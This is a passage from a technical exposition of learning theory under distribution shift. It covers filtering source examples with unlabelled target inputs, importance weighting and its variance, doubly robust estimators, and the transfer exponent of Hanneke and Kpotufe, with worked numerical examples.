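To make the newspaper example realizable on the source, the learner would need a class that contains every way of dividing the citizens into two equal parties. This class includes every possible labeling of any half of the citizens, because the other half can be labeled to make the parties equal, so its VC dimension is |X|/2. The sample size given by d/(εC) then grows with |X|, which removes the contradiction.

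Pagnoni and colleagues use a similar observation to argue that the lower bound shows little about distribution shift. They point out that the labelling in the hard case is difficult to learn even when source and target are the same. To predict the party of a random citizen with an average error of 10 percent, the pollster would need about 1.6 trillion answers from a population of 10¹², because a guess about anyone who has not been asked is wrong half the time.

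The user wants to classify readers, and one labelled reader would be enough to learn how. Compared with learning from target examples, shift turns a trivial problem into one that needs hundreds of thousands of examples. Pagnoni and colleagues instead compare learning under shift with learning the source, which was already hard. Their positive result applies when there is reason to believe that a simple rule fits the source. If the simple rule is known to hold only for the target, a small VC dimension does not limit the number of examples needed.

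### Using target inputs to discard source examples

Unlabelled target inputs can reduce the number of labels needed, so that it again depends on d and not on |X|. Urner describes a simple algorithm for a finite set of inputs under target realizability. It discards every source example whose input is not in the unlabelled target sample, then runs ERM over H on the rest.

The remaining examples all have inputs that occur in the target. Under covariate shift, their labels are correct for the target, so the perfect target classifier in H makes no mistakes on them. In the newspaper case, the algorithm discards every citizen in the poll who is not on the pollster's list of readers. The remaining citizens all support the same party, and ERM chooses the constant classifier that predicts that party.

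If the target inputs missing from the unlabelled sample have total target probability at most ε/2, the realizable bound with εC/2 in place of εC gives enough labelled source examples. To see why, take a classifier in H with target error above ε. The inputs in the unlabelled sample that it misclassifies have total target probability at least ε/2, and therefore source probability at least εC/2. Any source example with one of these inputs survives the filter and rules out the classifier. For d = 1, C = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1, about 2,900 labelled source examples are enough for every |X|. Urner's theorem has the same dependence on d, but its sample size grows as 1/C² because the proof includes a separate estimate of how many source examples survive.

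The unlabelled sample, on the other hand, has to be very large, because it must contain nearly all of the target's probability. Urner's theorem asks for

n ≥ 2|X| ln(3|X|/δ)/ε.

For |X| = 10¹² and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 620 trillion inputs. Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to obtain than labels, but few applications have that many.

For a finite set of inputs, the lower bound on the total sample size grows as √|X| and the upper bound as |X| log |X|, which is a large gap, although Ben-David and Urner describe their upper bounds as "almost matching" the lower bounds. The bounds are closer if the number of labels must stay fixed as |X| grows. The inequality for m(n + 1) then forces n to grow in proportion to |X|, so the algorithm's dependence on |X| is too high only by a logarithmic factor. The actual numbers still differ greatly. With 2,900 labelled examples and |X| = 10¹², the inequality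 requires about 103 million target inputs, while the theorem's guarantee requires 620 trillion.

A version of the algorithm for continuous inputs divides the cube into small boxes and keeps a source example if its box contains at least one target input from the sample. This works if the true rule and the perfect target classifier both have a margin γ, meaning that neither changes its label within distance γ of any place where target inputs occur. Boxes of side γ/√k are then small enough to have a single label each, and their number, (√k/γ)^k, replaces |X| in the formula for n. For γ = 0.1, there are 200 boxes in two dimensions, and about 35,000 unlabelled inputs are enough for ε = δ = 0.1. In ten dimensions, there are 10¹⁵ boxes.

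The filter is a crude form of importance weighting that gives weight 1 to inputs in the target sample and weight 0 to all others. A learner that knew the true importance weights could solve the hard case with a few source examples, so the lower bound also applies to estimating those weights accurately (discussed further in "Reweighting the training examples").

### When the output must belong to H

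In the newspaper example, an enormous poll could replace the list of readers, because the learner could memorise everyone's party. A proper learner cannot do this, because it must return a member of H. Some applications require a proper learner, for example because the classifier must run fast or be interpretable.

Urner proves that a proper learner may need target data no matter how many source examples it has, as in Ben-David's example of halfspaces on a square. Take three points on a line, with label 1 for the two outer points and label 0 for the middle one, and let H be the halfspaces. The source gives each point probability 1/3. The target is uniform over the middle point and either the left or the right point. Both possible targets have weight ratio 2/3, and each has a halfspace that labels it without error.

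No halfspace can contain both outer points without also containing the middle one, so every halfspace misclassifies at least one of the three. If it makes exactly one mistake, its target errors are as follows:

| Misclassified point | Target error with the left point | Target error with the right point |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 0 | 50% |

Every halfspace is therefore wrong on half the inputs of at least one target. A learner that sees only source examples behaves the same way whichever target is the true one, so for one of the two it has an error of at least 50 percent with probability at least 1/2. More source data cannot help, because a learner that already knows all three labels still cannot tell which mistake is harmless. The weaker definition of proper learning given by Redko and colleagues does not help either. It allows an error of ε plus a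 constant times the smallest target error in H, which is zero here.

A few unlabelled target inputs solve the problem. If any of them is an outer point, the learner knows which halfspace to choose. With six inputs, the learner succeeds with probability above 99 percent, even though it has to guess when all six are the middle point.

Urner also gives a general method for proper learning when each input has a fixed true label. The learner first finds any classifier g, in H or not, with a target error of at most ε/3. It then uses g to label a fresh sample of target inputs and runs an agnostic learner for H on that sample with accuracy ε/3. For any classifier in H, the error measured against g's labels differs from the true target error by at most ε/3. This difference can affect both the classifier the learner chooses and the best one in H. Adding the agnostic learner's own ε/3, the chosen classifier's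 target error is within ε of the smallest in H.

The second step needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² target inputs but no further human labels. Finding g is the difficult part, and it requires one of the assumptions that make learning under shift possible. For the three points, g can memorise the source labels.

Labels that a model assigns to unlabelled data in this way are called pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) applies them under covariate shift to kernel versions of generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Standard methods choose how strongly to smooth a model based on its performance on the source, so they neglect regions where target inputs are common but source examples are scarce. With pseudo-labels, the learner can choose the amount of smoothing for the target using only unlabelled target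 inputs.

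## Reweighting the training examples

In the two-scanner example, old machines produce all of the rural scans but only 1 percent of the city scans, so ERM chooses the classifier that fails on every old scan. A learner that knows how common old scans are in both places can count each mistake on an old scan 100 times and ignore mistakes on new ones. Importance weighting generalises this by multiplying each training error by the importance weight w(x) and choosing the classifier with the smallest weighted error. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

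For inputs with separate probabilities, let e(x) be the probability that a classifier is wrong about x. Then

weighted source error = Σ S(x) · (T(x)/S(x)) · e(x) = Σ T(x) · e(x) = target error.

The calculation assumes covariate shift, meaning that e(x) is the same in source and target, and it requires S(x) to be positive wherever T(x) is. It holds even if H contains no good classifier. In the example, the classifier that fails on old scans has a weighted source error of 1 percent times 100, or 100 percent, and the other has a weighted source error of zero. Weighted ERM chooses correctly once the sample contains an old scan, and a sample of 459 city scans contains at least one with probability 99 percent.

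### When the weights make a difference

Weights matter when choosing from H means trading accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Shimodaira studied this in regression, where a learner might fit a straight line to data that follow a curve. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the source is uniform between 0 and 2, and the target is uniform between 1 and 2. The best line for the source is 2x − 2/3, and its mean squared error on the target is 0.089. Weighting gives inputs above 1 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0. The best line is then 3x − 13/6, with a target error of 0.0056, a sixteenth as large.

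If the learner fits quadratic curves instead, the model is correctly specified, meaning that it contains the true rule. The curve y = x² is then best for every distribution of inputs, and weighting only discards the half of the data below 1. Ge and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2023, which Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) cite in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*. For a class of correctly specified parametric models, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data alone is minimax optimal for the target, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. This holds even when the importance weights are unbounded.

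Realizable classification is similar. If all weights are positive, a classifier has zero weighted training error exactly when it has zero unweighted training error, so weighted and plain ERM choose from the same classifiers. Both need on the order of d/(εC) examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Xu and colleagues extend the argument to flexible regression models, such as neural networks that grow with the sample and can approximate the true function ever more closely. If no weight exceeds 1/C, the mean squared error on the target is at most 1/C times that on the source. They show that unbounded weights often increase the error only slightly more. When the weights have a light enough tail under the source, the target error of a model fitted without weights is larger by only a factor of order log m. For two bell curves with different means, such as the heights of clerks and rowers, the factor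 can be larger but still grows more slowly than any power of m. In their simulations, the unweighted model sometimes did better than models fitted with the true weights.

### How a few large weights shrink the sample

A weighted average can have a large variance even when it is correct on average. Suppose now half of the rural scans come from old machines, while the city share is still 1 percent. An old scan then has weight 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a new one has weight 0.5/0.99, about 0.505. A typical sample of 1,000 city scans contains 10 old ones, which account for half of the total weight. Each mistake on an old scan adds 5 percentage points to the weighted training error, while each mistake on a new scan adds about 0.05 points.

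A weighted average of independent values has the same variance as a plain average of

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

of them. This number is the effective sample size. Here it is 1,000²/25,253, so the 1,000 city scans are worth about 40 rural ones. Rejection sampling does worse, because it keeps an average of only one scan in 50 and leaves the learner with 20.

In a large sample, the effective sample size is close to m/E_S[w²], where E_S[w²] is the second moment of the weights under the source. The Cressie–Read divergence for k = 2 depends on the same quantity. If the target is a bell curve with the same spread as the source, but with its mean s standard deviations away, the second moment is e^(s²):

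| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Second moment | Effective size of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1.2 |

When the features are independent, the second moment of the weights is the product of the second moments for each feature. With ten measurements, each shifted by one standard deviation, it is about 22,000, so 10,000 source examples are worth less than one target example.

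Differences in spread can be worse. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that for bell curves the second moment of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 71 percent of the target's. They tested both sides of this limit on points in the plane, where the label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle and H contains the lines that touch the circle. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted ERM learned quickly. At 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 examples and varied greatly from run to run. A narrow source produces few points far from its centre, and the weights of those few are so large that they determine which classifier has the lowest weighted error.

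Dividing the weights by their sum does not solve this problem, since the largest weight can still exceed the sum of all the others. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate, and Cortes and colleagues warn that it does not always improve the result.

### The bound with VC dimension

To choose among many classifiers, the learner needs weighted training errors that are close to the target errors for all of H at once. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that allows unbounded weights, provided that the learner knows them and their second moment is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

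target error ≤ weighted training error + 2^(5/4) · √(E_S[w²]) · ((p ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ))/m)^(3/8).

Here p is the pseudo-dimension of the set of loss functions of the classifiers in H. Pseudo-dimension extends VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the set fall above and below the thresholds in every possible pattern. For classification with a fixed true rule, the losses are 0 or 1, and p equals the VC dimension d.

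Weighting the losses doesn't change the pseudo-dimension of the class, however large the weights are, so the shift affects the bound only through the second moment. If w(x) is positive, the weighted loss at x exceeds a threshold exactly when the unweighted loss exceeds that threshold divided by w(x). The weighted losses therefore produce the same patterns as the unweighted ones, with different thresholds.

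For d = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and the second moment of 2.72 for clerks and rowers, the added term falls to 5 percent at about 1.8 billion examples. Much of that number is due to the exponent 3/8. Even without shift, the formula requires 436 million examples, whereas the standard bound used earlier requires 18 million.

When no weight exceeds 1/C, the usual square-root rate returns. For a finite H, with L = ln|H| + ln(1/δ), the bound is

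target error ≤ weighted training error + √(2 E_S[w²] L/m) + 2L/(3Cm).

The largest weight appears only in the last term, which shrinks faster than the one before it. The argument extends to infinite classes through covering numbers, which count how many classifiers are enough to approximate all the others. For a class of VC dimension d, weighted ERM comes within ε of the best target error in H with a sample size of order d·E_S[w²]/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The second moment E_S[w²] is at most 1/C, so for C = 0.01, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is 40 million examples. With the same numbers, the agnostic bound for plain ERM required about 4 billion examples and still divided the unavoidable errors by C.

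Some dependence on the second moment is unavoidable for this kind of estimate. Cortes and colleagues prove that, if H contains a classifier that is always wrong and m is not too small, some weighted training error differs from the corresponding target error by at least √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4m)) with a fixed positive probability. The proof uses the classifier that is always wrong. Its target error is exactly 1, but its weighted training error is the average weight in the sample, which fluctuates around 1. The result limits how well weighted errors estimate target errors, but a learner that only has to rank classifiers may do better.

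### Two problems that reweighting cannot tell apart

In 2009, Mansour and colleagues proposed a reweighting method that chooses weights to minimize the HΔH-divergence between the weighted source sample and the unlabelled target sample, without computing density ratios. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two problems and showed that this method is completely right on one and completely wrong on the other.

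H is again the set of thresholds, which assign label 1 to points below the cut-off. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform between 0.9 and 1. The two problems differ only in the target labels, which are all 1 in the first problem and all 0 in the second.

A cut-off at 0.7 misclassifies only the points above 0.9, so its source error is 10 percent. A cut-off at 1 misclassifies the points between 0.7 and 0.9, so its source error is 20 percent. Plain ERM therefore picks a cut-off that approaches 0.7 as the sample grows, and it gives the whole target label 0. Reweighting puts all the weight on source examples above 0.9, which have label 1, so the cut-off moves to 1 and the whole target gets label 1.

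| Quantity | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 1 | 0 |
| ½ div(S, T) | 90% | 90% |
| Joint error λ | 20% | 10% |
| Target error of plain ERM | 100% | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting | 0 | 100% |

The second problem, as first stated, violates covariate shift. An input of 0.95 has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, so source labels mislead a method that relies on them. Ben-David and colleagues fix this with the construction from their theorem about a small joint error, placing source inputs above 0.9 on odd multiples of a tiny step and target inputs on even multiples. Covariate shift then holds with either set of target labels, and the numbers in the table barely change if the step is small enough. The learner's data look the same in both problems, so they cannot be used to decide whether to reweight.

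The repaired example is consistent with the identity at the start of this section, which applies only when every target input has positive source probability. Matching samples produces weights even when that condition fails, because thresholds can hardly distinguish odd from even multiples. If the even multiples had a small source probability, a learner with the true weights would ignore the odd ones and need to draw labelled examples until one fell on an even multiple.

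### When the learner has to estimate the weights

The results so far assume known weights, but in practice the learner has to estimate them from two samples of inputs, one from the source and one from the target. One common method trains a model to tell target inputs from source inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the model gives x a probability q of coming from the target, the estimated weight is q/(1 − q). When q is close to 1, small errors in q cause large errors in the weight. For example, a q of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and a q of 0.99 gives 99.

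No method can estimate the weights well for arbitrary distributions. In the newspaper example, the true weights are 2 for readers and 0 for everyone else, and finding out which party the readers support takes on the order of √|X| examples. Guarantees therefore require assumptions about the distributions or the labels.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) studies the simpler task of estimating the target average of one unknown function f with values between −1 and 1. For example, f(x) could be 1 where a particular classifier errs and 0 elsewhere. The learner sees f only at source inputs. Adil and Błasiok prove that estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works if the learner drops every source example whose estimated weight exceeds a limit B. Many researchers had believed this approach would fail, because a small error in the denominator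 can produce a huge error in the ratio.

Let Ŝ and T̂ be the estimated distributions and ŵ their ratio, set to zero above B. Since ŵ·f is never larger than B, averaging it over S instead of Ŝ changes the result by at most about B times the total variation distance between S and Ŝ. The average over Ŝ is, apart from the dropped inputs, the average of f over T̂. Replacing T̂ by T changes that by at most about the distance between the two. The total error is therefore of order ε if

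- the distance between T and T̂ is at most ε,
- the distance between S and Ŝ is at most ε/B,
- inputs with true weights above B/4 have target probability at most ε.

Individual weights can still be wrong by a large factor, as long as the inputs concerned are rare enough.

The theorem requires on the order of B²/ε² labelled source examples. The proof bounds the variance of the weighted values by about B, so by Chebyshev's inequality on the order of B/ε² examples are enough. Even a learner that knows both densities exactly needs on the order of B/ε examples if inputs with weights above B have target probability 2ε. Those inputs have source probability at most 2ε/B, and the learner cannot tell whether f is 0 or 1 there without seeing one. For B = 100 and ε = 0.05, B²/ε² is 4 million, B/ε² is 40,000 and B/ε is 2,000.

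Estimating the densities takes additional examples, and how many depends on the family the densities belong to. For bell curves in k dimensions that are not too far apart, on the order of k²/ε² examples are enough, or k/ε² if the learner knows that each curve has the same unit spread in every direction. For other exponential families, which include many textbook distributions, Adil and Błasiok prove the first guarantee for weights from logistic regression, with a sample size that grows as 1/ε⁸. For ε = 0.05, that factor is 25.6 billion, compared with 400 for 1/ε². The exponent of 8 is only an upper bound, and a finer analysis of logistic regression lowers it to 2 for bell curves.

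Choosing a classifier from H requires estimating more than one average. The argument about Ŝ and T̂ covers all functions with values between −1 and 1 at once, so one set of estimated weights works for every classifier in H. But the sampling error must also be small for all these classifiers at once, so the number of labelled examples needed again depends on d.

A learner can also sometimes estimate the average of a function f over the target without weights. If f belongs to a class that is learnable from the source, the learner can fit f there to within ε/B and average the fitted function over the target inputs. Adil and Błasiok point out that the standard analysis of kernel mean matching, a popular weighting method, gives no better sample size than this approach.

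### Combining a weight model with an outcome model

Doubly robust estimators use both approaches, so that each can correct the other's errors. Lee and Ma give the first finite-sample bounds for such an estimator under covariate shift. They consider regression with squared error and outcomes between −1 and 1. The learner starts with estimated weights ŵ and a pilot model f₀, which is a first guess at the true average outcome f* for each input. From m labelled source examples (x_i, y_i) and n unlabelled target inputs u_j, it then chooses the function f that minimises

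(1/m) Σ ŵ(x_i) [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (f₀(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/n) Σ (f₀(u_j) − f(u_j))².

The last sum fits f to the pilot model's predictions on the target, and the first sum corrects for the pilot model's mistakes, measured on the source. If the weights are exact, the two terms that contain f₀ cancel on average, leaving the ordinary weighted error. If the pilot model is exact, the bracket averages to the noise in y, which doesn't depend on f, so errors in the weights don't bias the choice of f.

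When both are wrong, their errors multiply. On average, the bracket equals (f* − f)² − (f₀ − f)² plus noise, and

(f* − f)² − (f₀ − f)² = (f* − f₀)(f* + f₀ − 2f),

so an error in a weight counts only in proportion to the pilot model's error at the same input. Lee and Ma's bound on the excess target error is

4 · (error of ŵ) · (error of f₀) + terms that depend on m, n and the complexity of the class.

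Both errors are root mean squares over the source. For neural networks whose parameters have bounded size, the remaining terms fall as 1/√m and 1/√n. Suppose m = n = 10,000 and both errors fall as n^(−1/4), so each is about 0.1. Their product is about 0.01 and falls as 1/√n. The bound for plain weighting contains the error of ŵ alone, which is about 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the class contains f*. In this correctly specified case, Ge and colleagues found that ordinary maximum likelihood on the source is already optimal for many parametric models. Weighting is most useful when the class does not contain f*, a case the theorem does not cover. The product term would still appear in that case, because the same calculation works with the best function in the class in place of f*.

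For smooth models with k parameters, Lee and Ma state a faster rate, with an excess error of order 1/m + 1/n. The source sample's term is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much information source and target inputs carry about each parameter, and the target sample's term by k. This rate requires the product of the errors in ŵ and f₀ to be at most of order 1/√n. Lee and Ma write that it holds however inaccurate ŵ and f₀ are, but that cannot be true in general. If all the estimated weights are close to zero, only the last sum matters, and the learner reproduces the pilot model, including its mistakes, however large m and n are.

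The sampling-error terms still grow in proportion to the largest estimated weight, and with its square in the faster bound. The theorem also assumes ŵ and f₀ are given, so the learner should fit them on separate data, for instance on half of each sample.

Estimating the weights takes many examples when inputs have many features. For weights that vary smoothly with the input and have a light tail, Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of a neural-network estimate falls as n^(−2β/(k+2β)), up to logarithmic factors, where k is now the number of features and β measures smoothness. With 20 features and β = 2, the exponent is −1/6, so reducing the mean squared error to a tenth takes a million times as much data. The root mean squared error falls as n^(−1/12), so the pilot model's error would have to fall as n^(−5/12) for the product of the two errors to fall as 1/√n. If the pilot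 model's error falls no faster than the weights' error, the product falls no faster than n^(−1/6) and dominates the bound.

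## How labelled target examples change the rate

One labelled target example can settle a question that millions of source examples leave open, as one labelled reader would have in the newspaper example. But target labels usually cost more than source labels, so it matters how many source examples one target example can replace. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) worked this out for classes of finite VC dimension in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. Their learner has m labelled source examples and n labelled target examples.

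### The transfer exponent

The excess error of a classifier is its error minus the smallest error in H on the same distribution. The source has transfer exponent ρ to the target if, for some constant K and every h in H,

(target excess error of h)^ρ ≤ K · (source excess error of h).

If K = 1 and a classifier has a source excess error of 1 percent, its target excess error is at most 1 percent for ρ = 1, 10 percent for ρ = 2 and 22 percent for ρ = 3. In the realizable case, a positive weight ratio C gives ρ = 1 with K = 1/C.

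If some classifier is best on the source but not on the target, no finite ρ satisfies the inequality, so ρ is infinite. This happens with the red-pixel photographs, where the rule that depends on the pixel makes no source errors. Requiring ρ to be finite therefore rules out the pairs of distributions used to prove the impossibility theorems.

A finite ρ does not require bounded importance weights. Let H be the thresholds on a line, with the true cut-off at 0, and let the target be uniform between −1 and 1. The source covers the same range with density (ρ/2)|x|^(ρ−1), which vanishes at the cut-off if ρ is above 1. A threshold that is off by a distance t has

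target error = t/2 and source error = t^ρ/2,

so the transfer exponent is ρ. For ρ = 2, the importance weight at x is 1/(2|x|), which grows without limit near the cut-off. The weight ratio is zero and the second moment of the weights is infinite, so the bound of Cortes and colleagues for weighted ERM guarantees nothing.

Plain ERM on source examples still succeeds, but more slowly. Its target error is below 5 percent once the sample contains an input within 0.1 of the cut-off on each side. About 1,060 source examples or 104 target examples are enough to ensure this with probability 99 percent. For a target error of 1 percent, the numbers are about 26,500 and 530. Reducing the error to a fifth thus takes five times as many target examples but 25 times as many source examples. The restricted weight ratio C(ε) leads to the same conclusion here because it equals ε^(ρ−1).

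In other cases the transfer exponent is more informative than any weight ratio. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which source inputs lie on a small sphere, target inputs lie on a larger sphere with the same centre, and the classifiers are halfspaces whose boundaries pass through that centre. No input occurs in both distributions, so the weight ratio is zero. But each halfspace labels a point only by its direction from the centre, and its source and target errors are equal, so the transfer exponent ρ is 1.

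Unlike the HΔH-divergence, the exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. If we swap source and target in the threshold example with ρ = 2, a threshold off by t has a source error of t/2 and a target error of t²/2. The exponent is then 1/2, and source examples are more informative than target examples because more of them fall near the cut-off. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. The rest of this section assumes ρ ≥ 1.

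### The best achievable rate

Assume that the same classifier in H is best for source and target. The labels may still be noisier in one distribution than in the other, which covariate shift would not allow. The smallest excess target error that a learner can guarantee for all such pairs with transfer exponent ρ is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

min{ (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n)^(1/2) }.

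The number of source examples needed for an excess error of ε is therefore of order d/ε^(2ρ), and the number of target examples is of order d/ε². The VC dimension d multiplies both, whatever ρ is. Without label noise, and with a perfect classifier in H, the orders are d/ε^ρ and d/ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, these expressions give:

| Training data | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
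| Target examples only | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Source examples only, ρ = 1 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Source examples only, ρ = 1.5 | 8 million | 89,000 |
| Source examples only, ρ = 2 | 160 million | 400,000 |
| Source examples only, ρ = 3 | 64 billion | 8 million |

With label noise and ρ = 2, one target example is worth 400 source examples at this accuracy and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Target labels are therefore worth more when the classifier has to be more accurate.

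Hanneke and Kpotufe also cover the cases between the two columns. They assume that a classifier with excess error e disagrees with the best classifier on at most about e^β of the inputs, for some β between 0 and 1. The 2 in each exponent of the rate then becomes 2 − β, with separate values of β for source and target. Every distribution satisfies the condition with β = 0, and β = 1 corresponds to low noise.

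Because the rate is the minimum of a source term and a target term, a learner that uses only the more informative of its two samples loses at most a constant factor in error. The m source examples are about as useful as d(m/d)^(1/ρ) target examples. For d = 1,000 and ρ = 2, a million source examples are about as useful as 32,000 target examples. If the learner also has 32,000 real target examples, using both is like having 64,000, which lowers the error by only about 30 percent compared with using either sample alone.

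### Why no learner can do better, and where d enters

The lower bound again uses inputs that H shatters. In the version for β = 0, d inputs are equally likely in both distributions, and each has a "right" label that the learner does not know. A target example has the right label with probability (1 + ε)/2, and a source example with probability (1 + ε^ρ)/2. A classifier that is wrong about a fraction f of the inputs has a target excess error of fε and a source excess error of fε^ρ. Since (fε)^ρ is at most fε^ρ, the transfer exponent is ρ with K = 1.

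For ε = 0.05 and ρ = 2, the right label appears in 52.5 percent of target examples and 50.125 percent of source examples. Finding the right label for each of the d inputs takes on the order of 1/ε² = 400 target examples per input, or 1/ε^(2ρ) = 160,000 source examples per input. With d = 1,000, this gives the 400,000 target examples and 160 million source examples in the table. If both samples are much smaller, the learner is wrong about a constant fraction of the inputs. The full proof uses a set of at least 2^(d/8) labellings, any two of which differ on at least an eighth of the inputs, and shows that the data carry too little information to identify the true one.

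In this construction, source and target inputs have the same distribution, and transfer is slow only because source labels are noisier. This cannot happen under covariate shift, where the labels for a given input are equally noisy in both distributions. If the right label appears in 52.5 percent of examples in both, the exponent stays the same only if the d inputs are rarer in the source, with a total probability of ε^(ρ−1), or 5 percent. The learner then needs about 400 · 1,000/0.05 = 8 million source examples, which is of order d/ε^(ρ+1). The figure of 160 million is therefore a worst case that includes differences in label noise.

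The upper bound has a short proof. By the theory without shift, ERM on the target examples has a target excess error of order √(d/n), and ERM on the source examples has a source excess error of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. The definition of ρ converts the source excess error into a target excess error of order (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)). So one of the two classifiers achieves the best rate, and which one depends on ρ.

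### Learning without knowing ρ

Choosing between a source-trained and a target-trained classifier by testing both on fresh target examples and keeping the one with fewer errors can waste the source data. Suppose there is only one input, 51 percent of its labels are 1 in both distributions, and the source sample is large enough for the learner to identify the better label. With 100 target examples for training and another 100 for testing, each target sample has a 38 percent chance of containing more 0s than 1s. This happens in both samples about one time in seven, and the learner then rejects the correct source classifier.

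Hanneke and Kpotufe use the target sample only to exclude classifiers that are clearly bad. Their algorithm has two steps:

- keep every classifier in H whose error on the target sample is within a tolerance of the smallest,
- among these, choose the one with the fewest errors on the source sample.

The tolerance is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, or smaller for classifiers that rarely disagree with the best one on the target sample. Every classifier that passes therefore has a target excess error of at most about √(d/n). With high probability, the classifier that is best for both distributions also passes, so the final choice has a source excess error of order √(d/m) and hence a target excess error of order (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)). Because both bounds on the target error hold, the learner achieves the smaller one without knowing or estimating ρ.

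A variant swaps the roles of the two samples. It first keeps the classifiers that do well on the source, then chooses the one with the lowest target error. This resembles fine-tuning, and the learner can discard the source data after the first step. But the variant fails if the best classifier for the target does poorly on the source, because the first step removes it.

A learner can also decide which labels to buy without knowing ρ. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that spends equal amounts on source and target labels in each round and doubles the amount from one round to the next. It stops when the target examples alone guarantee an error of ε, or when all classifiers that fit the source sample nearly as well as the best one agree on almost all of a large unlabelled target sample. Its total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cheaper of buying only source labels or only target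 labels, provided that source and target share a best classifier and the labels are not too noisy.

### When source and target have different best classifiers

Let Δ be the target excess error of the classifier that is best for the source. If Δ is positive, more source data cannot in general reduce the error below it. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, prove that the best rate is then

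min{ (d/m)^(1/(2ρ)) + Δ, (d/n)^(1/2) },

where ρ now compares each classifier's target error with that of the best source classifier. A learner can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by keeping the source classifier unless the target sample shows it to be clearly worse than the target classifier. For d = 1,000 and Δ = 3 percent, target labels become the better basis once there are more than about 1.1 million of them, even if the source sample is unlimited.

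This rate is the best possible for the hardest pairs of distributions with given ρ and Δ, but for some pairs the two samples together give far lower error than either alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) give a regression example in *Help Me Help You*. The outcome is the first of two features plus noise of variance 1. In the source the two features are always equal, while in the target they are independent, and both have variance 1. H contains the multiples of the first feature and the multiples of the second.

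Suppose the learner has 10,000 source examples and 20 target examples. The source examples determine the multiplier precisely but contain no information about which feature matters. If the learner picks the second feature, its excess squared error on the target is about 2. The target examples alone identify the feature, but estimating the multiplier from them leaves an excess error of about 0.05. A learner that uses the target examples to choose the feature and the source examples to estimate the multiplier picks the right feature with probability above 99 percent, and when it does, its excess error is about 0.0001.

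The gain depends on the shape of H. If H contained all weighted sums of the two features, any weights that add up to 1 would predict perfectly on the source. Only the 20 target examples could show how to split the weight, which again leaves an excess error of about 0.05. *Help Me Help You* proves that when the class and the loss are both convex, as in ordinary linear regression, its refined measure of relatedness gives no better rate than using the better of the two samples alone.

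The paper's general method forms two sets of classifiers, those close to the best on the target sample and those close to the best on the source sample. It returns any classifier in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, it returns the classifier with the fewest source errors from a somewhat smaller version of the target set. This method gains from combining the samples when doing so helps, and never does worse than the rate for target data alone, up to constants. ERM on the pooled samples has no such guarantee. If all source labels are 0, all target labels are 1 and the source sample is larger, it is always wrong on the target distribution.

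### Choosing among classes of growing complexity

The results so far assume a fixed H, but in practice the learner also has to choose the class, for example by setting the width of a neural network. Here the candidates are nested classes H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ …. Without shift, having to choose adds little error. From n examples, a learner can achieve an excess error of order √(d*/n), where d* is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best classifier, without knowing which class that is.

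Under distribution shift, each class has its own d, ρ and Δ, and the last two can rise or fall as the class grows. Hanneke and colleagues show this for networks with one input and a layer of threshold units. For any non-decreasing list of exponents ρ, they construct a source and a target for which networks of width 1, 2, 3 and so on have those exponents, while Δ falls with each extra unit. The wider networks can then represent the target rule better but learn it more slowly from source data.

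Suppose, for example, that there are no target labels and two classes to choose from:

| Class | d | ρ | Δ | Error at m = 1 million | Error at m = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 | 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Large | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 17.8% | 3.2% |

Ignoring constants, the small class has lower error until m reaches about 160 million, after which the large class does. A learner that knows ρ and Δ for each class can choose the better class for a given m.

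Without that knowledge, a learner can achieve the rate of the smallest class that contains the best source classifier overall, or the rate for target data alone if that is better. In the table, this would be the large class, whose error is 17.8 percent at a million examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general, even if it may return a classifier outside all of the classes.

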